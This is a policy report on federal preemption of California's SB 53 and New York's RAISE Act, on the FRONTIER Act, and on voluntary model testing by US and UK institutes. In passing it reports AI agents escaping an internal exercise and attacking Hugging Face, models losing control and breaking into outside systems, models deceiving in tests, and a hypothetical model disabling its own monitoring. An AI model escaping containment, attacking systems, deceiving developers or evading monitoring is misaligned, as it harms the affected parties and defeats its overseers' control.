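Congress can override state statutes such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which is known as preemption. Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have attempted preemption several times since 2025. By early December 2026, they had not ended any duty in either law, but a bill before the House of Representatives would replace most of those duties with federal ones.

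### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution gives valid federal law priority over state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly by forbidding states to regulate a subject. A court can also infer preemption if a company can't obey both laws at once, if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do, or if Congress has regulated a field so fully that it left no room for state law. Inferred preemption is a weak threat to SB 53 because Congress has passed no law on catastrophic AI risk.

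A federal agency can override state law by regulation, but only with power that Congress has given it. An executive order can tell officials how to use their existing powers, but it cannot cancel a state statute. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this argument against each of the administration's moves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC firmly opposes preemption, but this argument is ordinary constitutional law.

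### The budget bill and the defense bill of 2025

The broadest attempt at preemption came in spring 2025, before either state law had its final form, when House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a federal budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that limited, restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It would have exempted laws that facilitated AI. Negotiators tried a five-year version, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

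If the federal preemption proposal had passed, California and New York could not have enforced their disclosure duties against developers until 2030 or 2035, and developers would have had no new duties to the federal government in exchange.

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that Republicans were circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws. Their leaders hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. They never published an agreed text, and Congress passed the bill in December without it, leaving the state duties untouched. Congress was still working on the next defense bill in early December 2026, so preemption language could still be added to that bill.

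### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which tried to weaken state AI laws without new legislation. According to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), California would be affected most because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

The order told the Attorney General to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with federal rules or is otherwise unlawful, but a judge has to agree before the law loses any force. The best-known target so far is Colorado's AI Act of 2024. xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law based on notices.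 The suits may have hurried the legislature, although Colorado had already postponed the act once. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act appears to have faced such a suit.

The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for federal broadband program funds left over after a state has paid to build its networks. A state can keep its law and give up the money, so the condition does not by itself end any duty under that law.

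Two other instructions affect disclosure more directly. The Commerce Department was to list onerous state laws, including any that might force developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. Listing a law leaves it in force but exposes the state to lawsuits and lost funding. An FCC standard could replace state disclosure duties only if Congress had given the commission authority over AI developers, but its main powers concern telephones, broadcasting and other communications. Broadband Breakfast did not include an FCC rule among the past year's main preemption attempts.

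On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's to the extent that the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the FTC is right, its theory would hardly affect SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because the proposed statement addresses the accuracy of AI systems and neither state law restricts what a developer's model may output.

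Political pressure has had a clearer effect than any of these legal steps. In 2026 a Republican legislator in Utah, Doug Fiefia, proposed a frontier AI bill, and the administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable". The bill died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The administration could not have repealed the law on its own, but it may have helped keep the bill from passing. California and New York have Democratic governors and legislatures, so a letter from the White House has less influence there.

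The last part of the order directed the White House science office to recommend a federal law that would preempt state laws in conflict with the administration's policy, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The White House published its recommendations on 20 March 2026 and asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". They did not change any duty under state law either, but they set out what Trump would prefer to sign.

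### The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike the moratorium, it would have replaced the state duties with federal ones. It would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the draft's definition of development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment".

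The federal duties closely resembled those in SB 53. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists a published safety framework for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, a report with each new frontier model, and incident reports within 15 days. These would have gone to CAISI, the federal testing institute, which the draft would have established in law. Large developers would also have had to hire a licensed auditor with access to company materials. The draft would have protected contractors as well as employees who reported violations of federal AI law.

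The draft was stricter than the state laws in some respects and looser in others. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that an incident did not have to cause actual harm to be reportable, so a theft of model weights would have counted even if nobody was hurt. But the draft did not cover incidents in which a model deceives its developer. It also exempted developers with revenue below $50 million from every duty, so a well-funded startup with no sales, which has light duties under state law, would have had none.

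Both the Future of Privacy Forum and DLA Piper thought the bar could apply to SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Its effect would have varied by duty. The bar was most likely to block the internal-use summaries, because a model used only internally is not yet deployed. A state could have argued that its incident rule still applied to models already on the market. The draft also covered laws on matters other than catastrophic risk. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would override California's training-data law, AB 2013.

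The draft never became a bill in that form. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan had faced considerable opposition over preemption.

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), one co-sponsor, Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana, cited a model's escape that week as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

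The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would send developers' filings to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It is stricter than SB 53 on most points:

- A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it happened. Stolen weights or a loss of control count even if nobody is hurt.
- A developer that redacts a published document must send the full text to the Under Secretary. California and New York do not require this.
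- The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and an independent auditor checks every year whether large developers follow their own.
- The largest developers must also hire a licensed organization that judges whether their safeguards are adequate, not merely whether they kept their promises.
- The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation.

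The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that neither state law gives anyone.

The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) interprets "loss of control" to include any model that breaks out of its test environment. If a court agreed, the bill would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion.

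Section 9 of the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The ban has no end date. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the ban's targets. But the bill does not define "new". California could argue that a duty in force since January 2026 is not new, or that a state duty is new only if it adds to the federal ones. The sponsors' summary supports reading the ban to cover SB 53, though a court would give more weight to the bill's text.

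The table compares the likely effects of the two proposals, taking the sponsors' view that existing laws are covered.

| State duty | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Replaced | Replaced, with federal minimum requirements |
| Transparency report | Replaced, but not for developers with revenue below $50 million | Replaced for all frontier developers |
| Internal-use summary | Replaced by confidential reports to CAISI | Replaced by summaries to the Under Secretary every three months |
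| Incident report | Replaced, with a 15-day deadline | Replaced, with a 72-hour deadline |
| SB 53's whistleblower protection | Unclear, with new federal protection | Probably survives, with no federal protection |
| New York's disclosure statement | At risk, with no federal equivalent | Probably replaced by yearly federal registration |

State officials would keep some of their access. A state attorney general could opt in to receive the incident reports and internal-use summaries, and could sue over violations of the federal duties. The bill gives no such right to Cal OES or New York's DFS office, so California's filings would move from an emergency agency to the state attorney general.

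The bill would also leave states considerable powers. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, such as the unfair competition and nuisance laws California is using against OpenAI. AB 2013 would mostly survive, because the bill covers disclosures about a model's training only where they relate to catastrophic risk. Section 9 does not mention safety standards or shutdown orders. On its wording, a state could lose the right to ask a developer for an incident report but keep the right to order the developer to switch off a model, which the sponsors are very unlikely to have intended.

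### A gap between the old duties and the new

If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the bar on state duties would apply immediately, because Section 9 has no starting date of its own. The Under Secretary would have 180 days, until 28 August 2027, to set up the channels for incident reports and internal-use summaries. Large developers would not need a federal framework until 1 March 2028.

A developer whose model escaped in April 2027 might therefore have no office to report the escape to. If lives were at imminent risk, the developer would have to tell the police. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying preemption of each state duty until its federal replacement was working.

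The Canary Institute warned that if a court struck down the federal disclosure duties, nothing in the bill would end the bar on state ones, so the country could permanently lose both. It also criticized the bill for giving the new office no money and no power to demand documents, and for leaving out the June draft's whistleblower protections. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors stronger AI safeguards, objects to the same omission in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

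The federal office would lack subpoena power, but Cal OES has none under SB 53 either. The lack of funding is more serious, because the federal office would replace a New York office that developers pay for and that has begun to hire.

### The November rewrite and the new Congress

After the November elections, Trahan changed the bill's treatment of state law. On 19 November, Trahan's office released a summary of the updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The new version would use "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that this would override weaker state laws but keep those that protect people more than the federal law does. The full text had not been published by the end of November.

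Under a federal floor, SB 53's 15-day deadline would probably give way to a 72-hour federal one, while its whistleblower protections would stand. Penalties are harder to compare. New York can seek up to $3 million for a repeat violation, which is more than the July bill's maximum of $1 million for a violation lasting one day but less than its maximum of $30 million for one lasting 30 days. Somebody would have to decide whether to compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole, and that decision could determine how much of SB 53 survived.

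Democrats won the House of Representatives in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced.

The election makes a bare moratorium very unlikely, but Congress could still pass a law that preempts some state duties. Trump can veto a bill with strict requirements, and the House's Democratic leaders can refuse to schedule one that mainly removes state protections. The most obvious compromise is some form of federal floor. It would disappoint companies that want a single rule, because states could keep adding their own requirements.

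### Letting a federal report count in both states

SB 53 and the RAISE Act already offer a milder remedy for duplicate reporting than preemption. Both let the state accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own.

SB 53 lets a developer satisfy California's reporting duty by meeting a federal standard instead. Cal OES must first adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document must be intended to detect, assess or reduce catastrophic risk, and its reporting standard must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The developer must then declare to Cal OES that it will follow the federal standard. After that, breaking the federal standard violates SB 53, so California's Attorney General could seek a penalty for a late federal report even if federal officials did nothing.

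Because guidance documents qualify, a developer could make a voluntary federal standard binding on itself by choosing it. But there is no general federal duty to report these incidents, so the clauses have had little to apply to. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would easily be strict enough to qualify.

The equivalence clauses cover only incident reports. A developer that used them would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports and file its internal-use summaries with the state. The clauses also leave the decision with state officials, whereas under preemption a state would have no say if a later administration stopped enforcing the federal duty. Equivalence solves most of the problem for a company worried mainly about filing the same incident three times, but very little for one that wants fewer duties overall.

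### The interstate commerce argument

Opponents of the state laws can also ask a court to strike them down under the Constitution without waiting for Congress to act. One argument relies on the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts have long inferred from it that a state law may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the law's local benefits justify.

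A frontier model sold in California is usually sold in every other state, and its developer may have trained it in Texas. If California requires a framework for that model, the developer will in practice follow it everywhere. Critics argue that this lets one state govern a national industry.

The Supreme Court made this argument much harder to win in 2023. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, it upheld a California law that barred the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs. The justices refused to strike down a law merely because it had large effects outside the state. SB 53 applies the same tests to Californian and out-of-state companies, and the developers it affects most are largely Californian. New York's act also requires some link to the state. A challenger would have to show that the burden a few documents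 a year place on interstate trade far outweighs the benefit of learning early about a dangerous model.

### The compelled-speech argument and xAI v. Bonta

The First Amendment is a more serious threat. It protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. Courts scrutinize a law much more closely when it makes a company express a view on a disputed subject than when it requires the company to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about its products, such as the ingredients of food.

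The closest test is xAI's lawsuit over another Californian law, AB 2013. Since 1 January 2026, that law has required developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on 29 December 2025 and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

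The company argued that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, takes its trade secrets without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires, and is too vague to satisfy the Fourteenth Amendment's due process guarantee. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* describes the case as a clash between AI transparency and these protections.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reported. The judge found that xAI had standing to sue but had not shown it was likely to win on any of the three claims. The ruling was preliminary, so xAI could still win with better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have published disclosures under the law.

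xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Its brief called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Bonta answered on 15 July that the law requires facts that help consumers choose between products, and called that "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). A week later the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief in favor of greater transparency. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from an advocacy group that supports California, expected the appeals court to rule before the end of 2026.

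A victory for California would help SB 53 but would not guarantee that courts uphold it. The same appeals court ruled in 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that a forecast of whether its model might cause a disaster is closer to those contested opinions than to a list of datasets. California would reply that SB 53 lets each company write its own framework and choose its own thresholds, so the state does not dictate what the company says.

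Some duties in SB 53 are more exposed to legal challenge than others. The published summary of catastrophic-risk assessments is the most likely target, because it requires a judgment from the developer, whereas a model's release date and supported languages are plain facts. The confidential filings are safer, since governments routinely require companies to report accidents and risks to regulators. SB 53 is also easier to defend than AB 2013 against trade-secret objections, because developers may redact trade secrets from published documents. If a challenge succeeded only against the public documents, Cal OES could keep receiving reports, but outsiders would be even less able to check them.

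The same reasoning would apply to federal disclosure duties, because the First Amendment also binds Congress. The Canary Institute's warning about the FRONTIER Act therefore matters, because a developer could welcome the bill's bar on state laws and then challenge the federal duties meant to replace them.

### The case for one national rule

Frontier models are used nationwide, and their worst risks cross state borders. The federal government has intelligence about foreign hackers and weapons programs that Cal OES will never see, and staff cleared to discuss it. If spies stole a model's weights, a federal agency could connect the theft with other attacks, while a state analyst would see only a single report. These are good reasons for a federal office to receive the reports, but they don't explain why a state office should stop receiving them.

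The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act also want to prevent what Representative Scott Peters called a "fifty-state patchwork". The existing patchwork is a modest burden because California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of an incident, and a developer can send the same facts to three offices. But the burden would grow with each new law. If a fourth state defined an incident differently and a fifth required its own audit, a company's engineers could spend the first days of an emergency working out which rules applied.

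The technology industry's best-known estimate of the cost is much larger. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) calculated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. So about 94 percent of the saving depends on how much state laws slow businesses' adoption of AI, but SB 53 regulates only a handful of developers and places no duties on the businesses that use their models. The association also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. Very few of those concern catastrophic risk, so the numbers are a poor argument against the frontier laws in particular.

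The state laws are already binding, though they have produced little information. The earlier federal reporting requirements ended the day Trump revoked Biden's order. A federal statute would last longer, but its usefulness would still depend on the officials who run it. The Canary Institute points to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal body that investigated major hacks. The government created it in 2022 and dissolved it by memo in January 2025, during an investigation. The proposed Under Secretary's office would be established by statute, but the Secretary of Commerce would fill it without Senate confirmation.

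Having several channels protects against the failure of any one of them. If federal officials ignored a warning, an official in Sacramento or Albany might act on it, and a developer would find it harder to keep every regulator from taking an interest. Preemption would remove that protection, so Congress should at least have the federal replacement running before it closes the state channels.

### SB 53 as a national standard

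Anthropic told California's legislators in 2025 that it would prefer a federal law, and SB 53 is an obvious model for one. SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, large developers have already written documents to comply with it, and two other states have copied most of it. The revenue threshold and 15-day deadline in the June draft came from SB 53. A national version would also cover developers that neither California nor New York could easily regulate.

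The objection is that a rule can be adequate for one state but too weak for the whole country. While SB 53 is only California's law, New York can require faster reports and Illinois can add audits. If Congress adopted the same text and barred states from going further, its weaknesses would remain until Congress acted again. Mollenkamp reported for Roll Call that Brad Carson, the president of ARI, made this complaint about the June draft, saying it would turn a floor set by the states into a federal ceiling.

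SB 53 lets developers set the thresholds and gives officials no way to test a model. Cal OES concluded that the law did not require a report of the year's best-known AI incident. If Congress copied SB 53 now, it would adopt rules that California's own government proposed to strengthen in November.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to have accepted part of this criticism, since their July bill shortened the deadline and dropped the injury requirement. But the bill would let the Under Secretary only raise the computing threshold, not lower it, which would make the threshold harder to correct as smaller models grow more capable. If Congress wants a single national threshold, it should let the office that receives the reports raise or lower it.

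## What state law compels and what testing institutes obtain by agreement

SB 53 and the RAISE Act entitle California and New York to documents about frontier models. Federal scientists have no comparable right, but developers have let them test the models, including some that the public has never used. Developers can end this access whenever they like, but the law requires them to keep filing with the states.

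### The American institute's agreements

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it to focus on national security risks, chiefly hacking and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI kept the institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but MeriTalk reports that it later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

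By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. Developers often supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. An ordinary commercial model will usually refuse to plan a cyberattack, so testing it mostly shows how well it refuses. Testing a version without the safeguards shows what the model can do, which is also what a thief who stole the weights could get it to do. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the institute can test in classified settings.

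A developer may refuse any of this. No statute lets the institute demand a model, and a company pays no fine for supplying one late or not at all. If testers find a dangerous ability, the company can still release the model, and NIST describes the improvements that follow from testing as voluntary. The institute can test without the developer's consent only when a model is open-weight and anyone can download it, as with the DeepSeek models it tested in 2025.

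By November 2026, the institute was a tiny division with no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It had a director, Chris Fall, in May. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That could make it awkward for them to conclude that a favored company's model is unsafe. Because the institute no longer publishes its findings, outsiders could not tell if staff softened one.

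### The federal response to Mythos

Access to a model helps an agency only if the agency is ready to use it. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in June 2026 federal technology leaders still had no clear direction on how to obtain Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, or use it on their networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks, got full access to Mythos Preview only around 10 June, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

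Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI models on 2 June. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that he had withdrawn an earlier version a few weeks before, when technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the signing. The new order gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may then voluntarily give the government early access to such a model for up to 30 days, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the clause that rules out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

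The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), calls it a significant choice to let an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of commercial AI. The NSA knows far more about hacking than any civilian testing office. But its test covers only hacking, so a model that is mediocre at hacking and good at deceiving its developer could escape review. SB 53 requires large developers to address both dangers in their frameworks.

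In mid-June, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau also forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. At the end of the month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved each partner. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in its model.

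The word "voluntary" understates the pressure on developers, and the testing agreements probably yield more than their terms suggest. But under this kind of pressure, a company can't look up what is required of it, and ordering a model offline doesn't in itself give officials new information about the model. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking for the criteria it used to assess models and the basis for its action against Anthropic.

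*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House completed the testing framework by its August deadline but would not disclose the contents or say who had seen them. The White House briefed companies on 4 August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it still had not released the text more than a month later.

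One public detail is that the review exempts open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Officials can test these models after release, but nobody can recall the weights by then, so a warning before release would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

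After the summer's incidents, in which several companies' models broke into outside systems, the administration asked for further promises. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give internal staff enough power to stop models from hacking, accept outside audits, and have a board committee review progress. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said it was only a start.

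In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path toward self-regulation, but one that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued instead that only regulation, strong legal liability and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

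The original accord had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to hold the board committee's meeting. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

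None of these dated commitments includes giving the government the auditor's findings, so a developer could meet every deadline without telling federal officials anything new about its models. Illinois's SB 315 also requires an outside audit, but the state's Attorney General can read the full report.

### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute's work is the best argument for voluntary testing. American companies have let it examine their models before release even though no British law requires them to. OpenAI reported that the institute's testers quickly found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.3-Codex. According to 高, the institute warned in the summer of 2026 that leading models had shown unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks in its tests. The filings SB 53 requires would not give officials this kind of evidence from anyone other than the developer.

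In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reported that Anthropic then limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

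The administration reversed itself within about three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). There is a sensible argument for fixing the holes a model can exploit before more people can use the model. But the British government had no legal way to object, and a developer that depends on Washington's goodwill has little reason to resist such a request. A similar request could not have excused Anthropic from sending its quarterly summary to Cal OES.

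### What each route delivers

The table covers California and, from January, New York. "Institute" means the American or the British one.

| Information | Can a state compel it? | Does an institute get it by consent? | Who has it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published risk policy | Yes, from large developers | It can read the public version | Everyone, apart from redactions |
| Pre-release test results | Only a summary from large developers, published by the day of release | Yes, and it runs its own tests | Developers, and the institutes for models they test |
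| Hands-on access to a model | No | Yes, sometimes without safeguards | The institutes, when a developer agrees |
| Risks from internal use | A summary of any assessment the developer has made | Sometimes, since CAISI has tested unreleased models | Developers, with summaries at Cal OES |
| Incidents | Four narrow kinds | No reporting duty in the announced agreements | Developers, with parts known to victims, invited evaluators and California's Attorney General |
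| Safeguards | A description | Yes, testers can try to defeat them | Developers, and the institutes for models they test |

The states are best at obtaining written policies, and the institutes are best at obtaining information that requires running the model. Neither reliably learns about incidents. Testing before release would not have revealed that OpenAI's agents had escaped from an internal exercise, and Cal OES decided that SB 53 did not require a report of the resulting attack.

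### Whether the states compelled the information that mattered

The first argument for the state laws is that they are compulsory. A large developer that withholds its framework from the public can face a penalty, but a developer breaks no law by withholding a model from CAISI. The state duties also reach companies that have not agreed to testing. Meta was not among the five developers with announced testing agreements in May 2026, but SB 53 applies to every company that meets its criteria. The state duties have also survived a change in federal policy, which the 2023 federal reporting order did not.

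The case against the disclosure laws is that companies write the documents themselves, choose which assessments to make and do not supply the model for anyone to check. The most informative evidence of 2026 came by other means. Hugging Face caught the intruders itself, and OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily let outside evaluators in. The New York Times obtained company emails showing that OpenAI's executives had pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks, according to Duball. California's Attorney General used subpoenas, not SB 53, to compel OpenAI's admission about its 80 losses of control.

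This list is biased toward the voluntary route, because even a good summary filed with Cal OES would be secret. Officials may know more than they can reveal, but SB 53 requires a summary to contain so little that it would be rash to assume they do.

The state laws may also have improved disclosures that they did not require. OpenAI could have withheld much of what it published in August, but SB 53's ban on misleading statements gave it a legal reason to describe the danger from its agents accurately. This is an improvement on the promises of 2023, though nobody can measure how much more candid it made the company.

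Arnold and Llerena point out another weakness of voluntary disclosure, which is that companies that offer information will attract more scrutiny than those that are less cooperative. OpenAI's long reports gave its critics and the state a lot of material to examine, while a competitor that published two paragraphs would have given them much less. A duty that applies to every company removes this disadvantage if it requires enough detail, but the four short items in a California incident report are not detailed enough.

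State law therefore does more to make disclosure binding, but outsiders have so far learned more from voluntary agreements. The documents that SB 53 requires companies to publish describe how OpenAI said it managed risk in July 2026, but do not mention that its agents had attacked anyone.

### Europe, the Federal Trade Commission and Congress

The European Union also compels disclosure. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models and report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident can be one death, serious harm to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, so the harm need not be catastrophic.

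The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, access to the model itself. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. At the rate of Anthropic's third quarter, a year's revenue would be $68 billion:

0.03 × $68,000,000,000 ≈ $2.0 billion

That is about 2,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. On paper, European officials can compel the hands-on access that American testers have to request. They have had this power for only four months, so there is little record of its use. The act applies to models that a company places on the European market, so it is debatable whether it covers a research model like the one involved in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never meant to release.

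The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to file written reports under oath without first suspecting them of breaking the law. It used this power in September 2025 to question seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about companion chatbots. In an inquiry into frontier risk, the FTC could demand the full assessments that Cal OES sees only in summary. But the FTC chooses when to ask, so an inquiry cannot replace a standing duty to report an incident within days.

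The Trump administration may be reluctant to use that power extensively. Duball noted that Trump left out the FTC when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in 2025, is also a vice chair of the task force that carries out the voluntary accord, according to Stan.

Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses but, like the FTC, they have to know what to ask for. Individual members can only request information. The five senators who wrote to the White House in the summer were in the minority and could not force an answer. Democrats will chair the House committees from January 2027 and may then use subpoenas to pursue similar questions.

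### Passing state reports to federal testers

Compulsory disclosure and voluntary testing could make up for each other's defects. Suppose a developer tells Cal OES in a quarterly summary that an unreleased model sometimes disables its monitoring. State officials cannot run the model to see how often. CAISI might be able to, but it may not know the model exists. If Cal OES told CAISI, federal testers could ask for that model by name, and a refusal would be informative. If CAISI then shared its test results with the state, the Attorney General could use them to judge whether the developer's summary was misleading.

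California's law lets Cal OES send incident reports to the federal government, but not developers' summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because these summaries are among the most likely sources of national security information, and the federal government will take the lead on national security, as it did with Mythos. They accept that companies need firm guarantees of confidentiality. A short amendment could let Cal OES share the summaries with named federal testers under the same confidentiality rules.

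Cal OES is not publicly known to have sent any report to the federal institute. It may have had none to send, since no frontier developer is publicly known to have filed an incident report. California officials might also hesitate to share a sensitive summary with an institute whose staff report informally to a White House that has tried to override the state's law. Sharing federal findings with California would also be difficult, because the federal tests of hacking ability are classified.

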